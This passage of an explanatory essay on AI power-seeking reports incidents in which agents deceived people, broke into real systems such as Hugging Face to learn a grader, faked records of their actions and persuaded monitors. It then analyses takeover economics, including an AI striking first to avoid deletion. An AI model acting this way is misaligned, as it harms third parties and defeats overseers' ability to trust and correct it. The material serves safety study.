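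Other agents in 2026 deceived people more readily. The journalist Glyn Moody describes two cases in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

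### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's models also attacked real organizations in 2026. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company treated the problem mainly as an operational failure. An outside partner had built hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline but were connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they kept writing that they were in one.

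In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident. The company now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It blamed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

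Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. It tried to use online payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to get an account it needed, and it eventually published malicious software that real organizations installed. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the environment was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked about as often and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

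The other models behaved differently:

- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode, however, the model usually kept attacking.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization.
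- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

These models were all looking for a flag, as instructed, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The drop is encouraging, but nobody knows what either rate would be on the real internet.

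### Four explanations

The first explanation is instrumental reasoning. Mythos 5 sought money to get an account, and it sought the account to get a flag. The OpenAI agents sought access to Hugging Face to understand the grader, so that they could pass. They wrote down much of this reasoning, which is the same kind as that of Omohundro's chess robot.

But an agent also needs this kind of planning to be useful, since it has to find a flight before it can book a trip. Instrumental reasoning explains how the agents got from their task to a break-in, but not why they were willing to go through with it.

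Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness. This fits the four Claude incidents well, especially the one in which Opus 4.7 barely questioned whether it was allowed to attack. Recklessness is compatible with instrumental reasoning, because the classic argument also depends on an AI caring too little about the harm it does while pursuing its goal. But unlike the AI in that argument, a reckless agent may have no plans beyond the current task.

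Training is a plausible source of the recklessness. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run and that the training had reinforced it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased during the run.

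In the transcripts, the agents went to great lengths to fake records of their actions but did not try to hide their written reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. METR suggests that training may explain the difference, because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning. If so, the agents' deception was aimed at the kind of grader they had learned to expect.

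The evidence about Anthropic's models is less clear. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it didn't become more common as training continued, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause. More training aimed at good behavior reduced the biased reasoning.

The remaining explanation is that the models were imitating stories about AI. The OpenAI agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and one authorized an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", a term from video games. The blackmail test resembles the plot of a thriller, so imitation may well explain part of that result. Imitation is a weaker explanation of the Hugging Face attack, since few stories are about AI systems trying hard to learn how a benchmark is scored. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents, for example by training a similar model without such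 stories.

The Hugging Face attack probably happened because training rewarded cheating and persistence, and the agents then used instrumental reasoning to find new ways to cheat. Imitation may also have influenced how they talked and perhaps how readily they formed a group.

The behavior could still be dangerous. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that a model's training and the characters it imitates could give it a tendency to seek power even where power is no use to it. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack serves any larger plan. It could then do serious damage in pursuit of a takeover that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AI systems that seek power rationally. The OpenAI agents showed the same mix of skill and poor judgment when they carried out a difficult break-in for no benefit.

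Yudkowsky interprets the models' politeness differently in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026). He argues that the part of a model that chats with people and apologizes for its mistakes doesn't control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who probably believed his own assurances of peace and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began.

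If Yudkowsky is right that the part of a model that talks is separate from the part that does the work, then asking a model about a hypothetical case, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o and the cancer cure, tests only the part that talks. The separation can't be complete, though, because the part that does the work still responds to what people tell it. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

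### Have events confirmed instrumental convergence?

Some people who had long expected AI to seek power saw the attack as vindication. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called it "exactly what has been predicted" and listed instrumental convergence as a clear secondary motive. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality, in a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

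A month later, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argued that the thesis was too vague to have predicted much. Arepo, who also wrote the earlier post about orthogonality, claims no expertise in the field. He or she argues that sweeping predictions made before there is any evidence have a very poor record, and that people have used "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction. Arepo adds that even on the most favorable reading, the thesis is a much worse guide to AI behavior than a good theory should be.

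The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the charge that the thesis is vague. If an agent that protects itself and an agent that sacrifices itself for the group both confirm the thesis, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The version Tarsney defends is precise enough to avoid this problem, but it applies to agents with random goals, which the OpenAI agents didn't have.

"Incoherent" is too strong, however. Omohundro predicted this kind of break-in in 2008. The OpenAI agents showed no sign of a drive to dominate, which LeCun and Zador thought AI would lack, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

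The attack is still poor evidence of *convergence*, because the agents' goals were so similar. They had different programs to break into, but nearly all of them were trying to pass the same test, and almost all were copies of one model, so their similar methods are unsurprising. A better test would give agents many unrelated goals and check whether they still sought access and resources that were available but not obviously relevant.

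Omohundro's prediction is also hard to separate from a more ordinary one, that a more capable agent will cheat in more elaborate ways. Anyone who knew about cases like the tomato-watering agent with a bucket over its head could have predicted that without a general theory of power.

The incidents therefore support a modest version of the thesis, that capable agents will seek access and resources that help with their task, even against people's wishes, unless something restrains them. They are much weaker evidence for the claim that most goals would lead an AI to take over.

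### Would a superhuman AI behave the same way?

These incidents are the best evidence so far that an AI can understand a rule and break it anyway. The agents knew OpenAI didn't want them to attack another company. A superhuman AI could also break rules it understands.

These incidents also give reason to doubt that AI systems will keep each other in check. The OpenAI agents had separate tasks and no instruction to cooperate, yet most of those on the message board joined the attack, and almost none considered reporting it. AI systems that only read the transcripts had trouble too. METR found that its AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Other monitors would have caught it, and OpenAI says that its current system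 would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Using AI to monitor AI can work, but the monitors need some protection against being persuaded by the systems they watch.

How often this happens is harder to say. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four it reported, and only a small fraction of OpenAI's agents found the message board. Carlsmith would want this good behavior to count as evidence, and it should. But most of those models had no opportunity to do anything comparable, and a superhuman AI would have many more opportunities. The OpenAI agents that found the message board normally joined in.

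The evidence doesn't show whether an AI would want lasting control over humanity. As far as anyone can tell, these agents wanted to finish a task that would be over within days. As LeCun said of the coffee robot, an agent like that has no use for power once its task is done. That point wouldn't apply to an AI running a company for years, but none of these incidents involved one. METR's investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse if the circumstances had called for it.

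Greater intelligence could make this behavior better or worse. A smarter agent might have worked out that OpenAI's grader didn't check its methods, submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone. Or it might have hidden the whole operation from OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

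Both companies' agents showed some of their worst behavior when they had no acceptable way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up before it broke into anything. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for saying that a task is impossible, or for stopping safely. In Carlsmith's terms, this raises the value of an agent's best alternative to breaking the rules, and it takes few resources. An AI with large ambitions of its own would need a much better alternative to keep it from breaking them.

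## Would trading with humans pay an AI better than taking from them?

If a superhuman AI could buy whatever it wanted from humans at a good price, it might have no reason to fight them for it. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

### Why a superior party might still trade

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 computer chips or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one chip or one meal. The AI gives up ten chips for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in making meals, even though he is a hundred times slower at it.

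If they agree on a price of five chips a meal, the AI gets each meal for half the chips it would have given up to make one, or 18 seconds of work instead of 36. The person gets five chips for an hour's work, in which he could have made only one himself. Any price between one chip and ten would benefit both, but as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out, the theory doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

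The example works only because the AI's time is scarce. If it could start another copy of itself for next to nothing, the copy could do the cooking without anyone having to make fewer chips. The economics writer Noah Smith therefore argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on energy and land for data centers.

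*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues more optimistically that people and AI systems are different enough to specialize and trade, so people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. But it accepts that comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have work, not that the work will pay enough for them to eat.

### Trade compared with seizure

Both of these arguments are about jobs and assume that the AI respects property. Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading and leaves out robbery. Stuart Armstrong made this objection in 2013, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI saves 10 joules if it swaps two hamburgers for a video, but it can make 500 videos if it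 takes the 10,000 joules the person would have used.

The energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing to steal the energy, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. (Armstrong's figure is one in fifty thousand, which seems to leave out the loss of the trade.) A severe enough penalty for failure would change this. People who already have some way to protect themselves can expect the AI to trade with them, but the prospect of trade gives them no extra protection.

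Rich countries rarely conquer their trading partners, even when they could win. Armstrong gives several reasons, most of which may not carry over to an AI. Hardly any country is better than another at everything. Much of a country's value lies in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which the invader would have to rebuild. War also damages the invader, and its leaders have to persuade their own public to support the war.

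The person who makes meals also needs land and energy to live. Suppose he works eight hours a day, which saves the AI 40 chips, and that the same land and energy could instead run a machine with 1% of the AI's output. That machine would make 10 chips an hour around the clock, or 240 a day. The AI does better by trading with him than by ignoring him, but it would do even better by taking his land and energy.

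Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), gives two historical parallels. Ricardo's theorem didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because it isn't always profitable to pay a horse enough hay to live on. Nor did it mean that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. (They did a good deal of trade, especially in furs and deerskins, and took the land anyway.)

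Even if nobody steals anything, the person could end up badly off if he doesn't own his land. If he does own it, he could rent it out for up to 240 chips a day, which would buy 24 meals even at ten chips each, so he would be richer than when he worked. If he is a tenant, he has to match that rent, but his eight meals a day sell for only 40 chips.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* works through a similar problem for a whole economy. It uses a standard formula for total output:

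*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>a</sup> × *K*<sup>b</sup> × *W*<sup>c</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and railroads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*<sup>a−1</sup> × *K*<sup>b</sup> × *W*<sup>c</sup>

Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls when the number of workers grows and nothing else does. AI systems that can do any job are in effect extra workers. Suppose, with made-up exponents, that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100, the wage falls by about 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage still falls by 37%, because the amount of land is fixed.

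Better technology could more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI considers that plausible for many years but not forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years. Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to live, some workers starved, and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. If AI systems could do the work instead, there might be no shortage, and wages could stay below that level. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, likewise finds that wages would converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace human work.

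The Epoch AI article's guess is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance within a century. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. They would then depend on the AI systems, or whoever controls those systems, to keep respecting their claims.

### Thompson's four games

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that an AI might respect those claims out of self-interest. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. The paper considers how the AI would get the zinc in four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

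**Governments can punish the AI.** The AI would most like to steal the zinc and get away with it, but if it expects governments to fine it or limit its electricity, it does better by paying the market price. The threat is credible only if punishing a theft costs people less than putting up with it. Nobody would spend $3 million to punish the theft of $1 million worth of zinc, so an AI might get away with many thefts of that size.

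**The AI has rivals.** Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the territory nearby. If it steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. It may therefore prefer to take little enough that they stay. The threat of moving restrains the AI only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests that it might, for instance because it needs less zinc, but a rival that wants zinc just as badly might take just as much.

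If the AI rules alone, people can't flee, but they can still produce less. If it takes all of their zinc this year, they have little reason to mine much next year. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because the bandit gets more in the long run by taxing people than by plundering them.

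Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first period if it steals everything, and *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later period from people who have lost the incentive to produce. Let *T* be what it gets in every period from a tax, with *T* less than *S* but more than *s*. The discount factor here is *δ*. The two policies are then worth:

Taxing: *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*)

Stealing: *S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

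Multiplying both values by (1 − *δ*) shows that taxing is at least as good if *T* ≥ *S* − *δS* + *δs*. This rearranges to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the drop in the AI's takings after a theft, discounted by one period. The right side is what the AI gives up today by not taking everything. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190. The same inequality applies when an AI with rivals chooses between taxing and stealing.

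**The AI has only one chance to take anything.** This might happen if many AIs each had a weak hold on the same people. The AI has no future takings to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds. People know this and produce only enough to live on. The AI can now steal the little they have, which isn't worth the trouble, or ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they will mine later. It pays in advance if

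*βE* ≥ *I*

where *E* is the value to the AI of buying the zinc, *I* is the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* is the discount for waiting. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, it pays when *β* is at least 0.8. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what they have. The model comes from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

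| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Impose fines or cut its electricity | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people more than the theft |
| The AI has rivals | Move to a rival's territory | Skims | The AI is impatient, or the rival is just as greedy |
| The AI rules alone | Produce less after a theft | Taxes | The AI is impatient |
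| The AI has one chance to take anything | Produce only enough to live on | Pays in advance | The AI would rather do something else |

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly threaten to punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson thinks a superhuman AI would probably be patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. Training an AI to care only about the short term might therefore backfire by making it more inclined to plunder.

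In Saklakov's model, by contrast, patience gave an AI more reason to confront humans. The two results are compatible because humans can still shut down Saklakov's AI, whereas they can no longer threaten the lone ruler in Thompson's model. Even an AI that could live forever might be impatient before it became the lone ruler, if it expected its developers to replace it next month.

Even if Thompson is right that the AI would avoid the worst outcome, people could still fare badly. When the AI has rivals or rules alone, it never buys anything from people, because taking is always more profitable than paying. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would give them food, medical care and education as far as this raised their output. Humanity would survive under such a ruler but would have lost control of its future.

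### What if machines can do the mining?

In Thompson's model, the AI gains more from taxing people than from robbing them because it depends on them to produce the zinc. If it robs them, output falls and stays low. In a footnote, Thompson defends the assumption that the AI depends on people by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI may be better at mining than people are, but it would rather use its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave the mining to them. This is a good reason to keep human miners if the AI is short of computing power, but a poor one if it is short of land or energy, which the miners also use.

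Suppose the AI has another option, which is not in Thompson's paper. It seizes everything, spends part of the proceeds on mining machines, and is left with 50 in the first period. The machines then yield 60 in every later period. These numbers are purely illustrative, but they are on the same scale as the 100, 40 and 10 above. Replacing people is worth

50 + 60*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

| Discount factor | Taxing | Stealing | Replacing people |
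|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 | 104 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 590 |

Replacing people yields more than taxing them at every discount factor, since the AI gets 50 rather than 40 in the first period and 60 rather than 40 in every later one. An AI with a discount factor below 0.5 steals, and a more patient one replaces people. Patience protected people when the AI needed their labor, but here it gives the AI a reason to invest in replacing them.

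The machines don't have to be as productive as the miners. A tax of 40 leaves people with 60 of the 100 units they produce, but the AI keeps everything the machines yield after upkeep, so it gains in the long run if that is more than 40. High installation costs would not necessarily stop it. If the machines left the AI 300 in debt in the first period but yielded 60 afterward, it would install them at any discount factor above about 0.944. But if they cost no more than before and yielded only 30, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep taxing people.

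The AI could also put its machines somewhere else and continue to tax people. It has a reason to remove people only if the machines need the ore, land or electricity that people use.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less or cause less harm in other ways. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI would have no use for anything they made and could take anything else they had.

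Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a more general condition for trade to protect people. Humans and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If *θ* is 0.7, it would be 30% less productive without people, so an AI that cared nothing for them would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep their help. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal can leave both sides better off only if

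*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − *θ*

If people need 20% of the resources, such a deal is possible when *θ* is 0.7 but not when it is 0.85. Greater capability affects this condition only if it makes the AI more independent. Otherwise, it increases what the AI produces with and without human help by the same proportion.

People can also protect their share by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy a fraction *d* of the AI's potential output, they would need *x*<sub>h</sub> to be less than 1 − *θ* + *d*. But a fixed number of missiles destroys a smaller fraction of a larger economy, so this leverage also shrinks unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output.

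Even if a deal is possible, it may be bad for people. In a negotiation, each side can be sure only of what it would get if the talks failed. For humans this could be less than they had before AI, since the AI might outbid them for land and energy. An AI with enough bargaining power could then pay them just enough to keep them working. Mohseni argues that competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − *θ*. If several groups of people could supply the same thing, they would undercut one another until none of them gained from the deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, could do well while everyone else lost out.

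Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature. Almost all animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and were once free-living bacteria. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a pathway that made it unnecessary. Similarly, most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

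Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and says that the model doesn't prove this. An AI could be superhuman at science and still rely on people to repair its power lines. New tasks for people might also keep appearing, in which case trade could continue to protect them. It would make sense to measure how much of what AI systems need, including labor, chips and electricity, still requires human work.

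### Would humans be cheap enough to spare?

An AI that has no use for people might still leave them alone. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for Earth and still collect nearly all of the light.

Yudkowsky answers with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. You could try to sell him a cookie for that price, but he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he probably wouldn't spend any of it on you, because he could make only about two billion such purchases and there are far more things than that to buy. Whether you get the money depends much more on whether he wants to give it to you than on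 how rich he is.

An AI with modest wants might need only a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to last. If a company's AI settled in the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. And an AI with a hundred different wants would have a reason to surround the Sun with solar collectors if more energy could always satisfy even one of them a little better.

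This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are safe because the solar system is so large. But if sparing them takes so little of an AI's resources, a very weak reason to do it might be enough. Yudkowsky himself calculates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He says an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could easily do so.

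The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might well care enough about humans to spare them. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, and they care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. Christiano thinks they would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to it. An AI learns from human writing and has to appear kind during training, so he sees no good grounds for near-certainty that it would care a million times less. Even a trillionth of an advanced civilization's resources might be enough to keep humans alive. In the forum discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that such a civilization could also make humanity harmless with less than that, without killing people.

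How an AI weighs its goals determines whether a slight concern for humans would get them even a slight share of resources. Mohseni describes an AI that values every additional unit of resources for its own goal, such as making paperclips, as much as the one before. Suppose the share people need would be worth 999 to the AI for its own goal, and the welfare people would have with that share counts as 1 on the same scale. The AI must then put at least 99.9% of its total weight on human welfare before it will give up the share. If it puts only a trillionth of its weight there, people will probably get nothing, because the AI will always prefer to use the resources for paperclips.

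The result is very different for an AI that values each additional unit less than the last. Suppose it puts weight *w* on humans, gives them a share *x*, and chooses *x* to maximize

(1 − *w*) log(1 − *x*) + *w* log *x*

The best choice is *x* = *w*, so people get a trillionth of the resources if the weight is one trillionth. An AI with a mix of competing wants, as people have, might behave more like this. Mohseni accepts that an AI needs much less concern for humans if its own goals are easier to satisfy.

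Competition could gradually remove even a slight concern for people, since AI systems that give people nothing have more left to invest in growth. But this pressure would be weak if the generous systems gave away very little. In Mohseni's model, they are not outcompeted as long as the expected penalty for giving nothing is at least as large as the share they give away, so if that share is a trillionth, almost any penalty is large enough.

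Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways, few of which would be good for people. It might grant every human wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might also alter people to suit its own tastes, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

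They say these are illustrations, not predictions. The examples are a strong argument against expecting slight concern to produce a wonderful future. They are weaker evidence that everyone would die, because people survive in some form in several of them.

Timing may be a more serious problem for the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humans. Earth is a negligible part of what an AI might eventually control, but nearly everything it could use at first is here. If it were racing a rival or trying to avoid a shutdown, it might build factories and power stations too quickly to keep the climate livable. In the same discussion, Christiano calls the by-products of rapid industrialization a much more important danger than blocked sunlight. He also thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win a conflict. Although he hopes an AI would care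 slightly about humans, he has put the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

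## Would law, rights and rival AIs keep it peaceful?

An AI that could profit by robbing people might still leave them alone if other powerful agents would punish it. Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that an AI with alien goals would usually do best to work, trade and obey the law, as selfish people mostly do. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could earn money legally and buy them. A takeover might fail, and the more accomplices the AI needed, the more likely one would be to expose the plan. Even a successful war would destroy some of what the AI hoped to gain.

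This argument assumes that many agents have comparable power. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that everyone whose goals a takeover would hinder has a reason to resist it, including AIs that care nothing for humans. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would fight one about to turn the world into postage stamps. Barnett adds that an AI strong enough to conquer the world easily could also get more of what it wants by negotiating, so it might gain less from conquest.

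The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly cares whether the locals will respect her property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. Robots that robbed humans would then weaken the rules that protected their own property. He expects people's savings to buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in such a rich world.

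No AI can follow Barnett's advice today, because the law treats AIs as property. They can't own money, and nobody is legally required to keep a promise to them.

### How rights might change the payoffs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal position makes conflict more likely. A company that finds its AI pursuing goals of its own will want to delete or retrain it, just as software companies replace buggy programs, and the courts and police will side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, against both the company and everyone who might help it.

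Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game. To "attack" means to stop the other side from pursuing its goals for good, which humans could do just by deleting the AI. The payoffs under present law are:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing if they don't. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 if they don't. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the order of the numbers rather than their size. The order assumes that attacking is much better than being attacked, and that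 a fight between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it, but a right not to be deleted might. Suppose this right raised the AI's payoff from submitting to its owners from 0 to 1,500, and left the owners with 3,500. The AI would rather submit than fight, which would give it 1,000, and the owners would rather exploit it than leave it alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to the attacker instead of 5,000, no such right could keep the peace. The AI would need more than 1,000 to submit, which would leave its owners with less than they could get by leaving it alone. If they did leave it alone, it would do better to attack. People would also have to give something up whenever they honored the right, so the AI might doubt that they would keep doing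 so.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make enforceable contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who wrongfully damages them or their property. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If the AI couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate the computing time. If it couldn't sue over damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it handed over the vaccine.

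The two sides couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then another. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, each side gains 3 from every such trade. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. The game then looks like this:

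| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but it still does best to attack if it expects an attack, so peace depends on trust. If an AI expects 5,001 from trading, it should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that humans will too. That threshold falls to 50% if it expects 6,000, and to about 17% if it expects 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems safely, because giving up that opportunity would make people's good intentions easier to believe.

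Evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these studies could have replaced the other with machines, as a superhuman AI might be able to do with humans.

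### How much trade is enough?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only for a very patient AI. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only

3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300

which is far less than 5,000. The discount factor per trade would have to be above 0.9994. An AI that made thousands of trades a day might easily meet this condition, since it would hardly have to wait between them. In yearly terms, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would need to gain at least 5% as much from a year of trade as from a successful attack.

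The model also fixes the value of a successful attack at 5,000, while the gains from trade keep growing. If the AI could replace people with machines, as in the mining example, its income after a war might keep growing too.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would fail with a "high-power" AI, one to which humans had nothing left to offer and for which they could not make an attack risky. If the first candidates for rights are like this, they write, "We are dead either way." They propose rights for moderate-power systems, which could seriously threaten humanity but would risk something by attacking. They think even a superintelligence could be moderate-power if it were short of computer chips rather than energy.

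### Why do wars happen at all?

Two sides can have reasons besides trade to keep the peace. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) applies this bargaining theory to AIs roughly as powerful as humans.

Suppose a war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources in dispute, and the AI would win the rest with probability *p*. It can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, while humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer a settlement to war if the AI's share *x* satisfies

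*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If humans and the AI each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect an average of 40% of the resources from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both.

A peaceful settlement could still be bad for people. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 2% of the resources, humans could expect to keep only about 1% to 3% in a settlement. That share might be enough to make people wealthy in Hanson's rich world, but it might not feed everyone on a crowded Earth.

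According to Fearon, rational opponents fight mainly because they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs.

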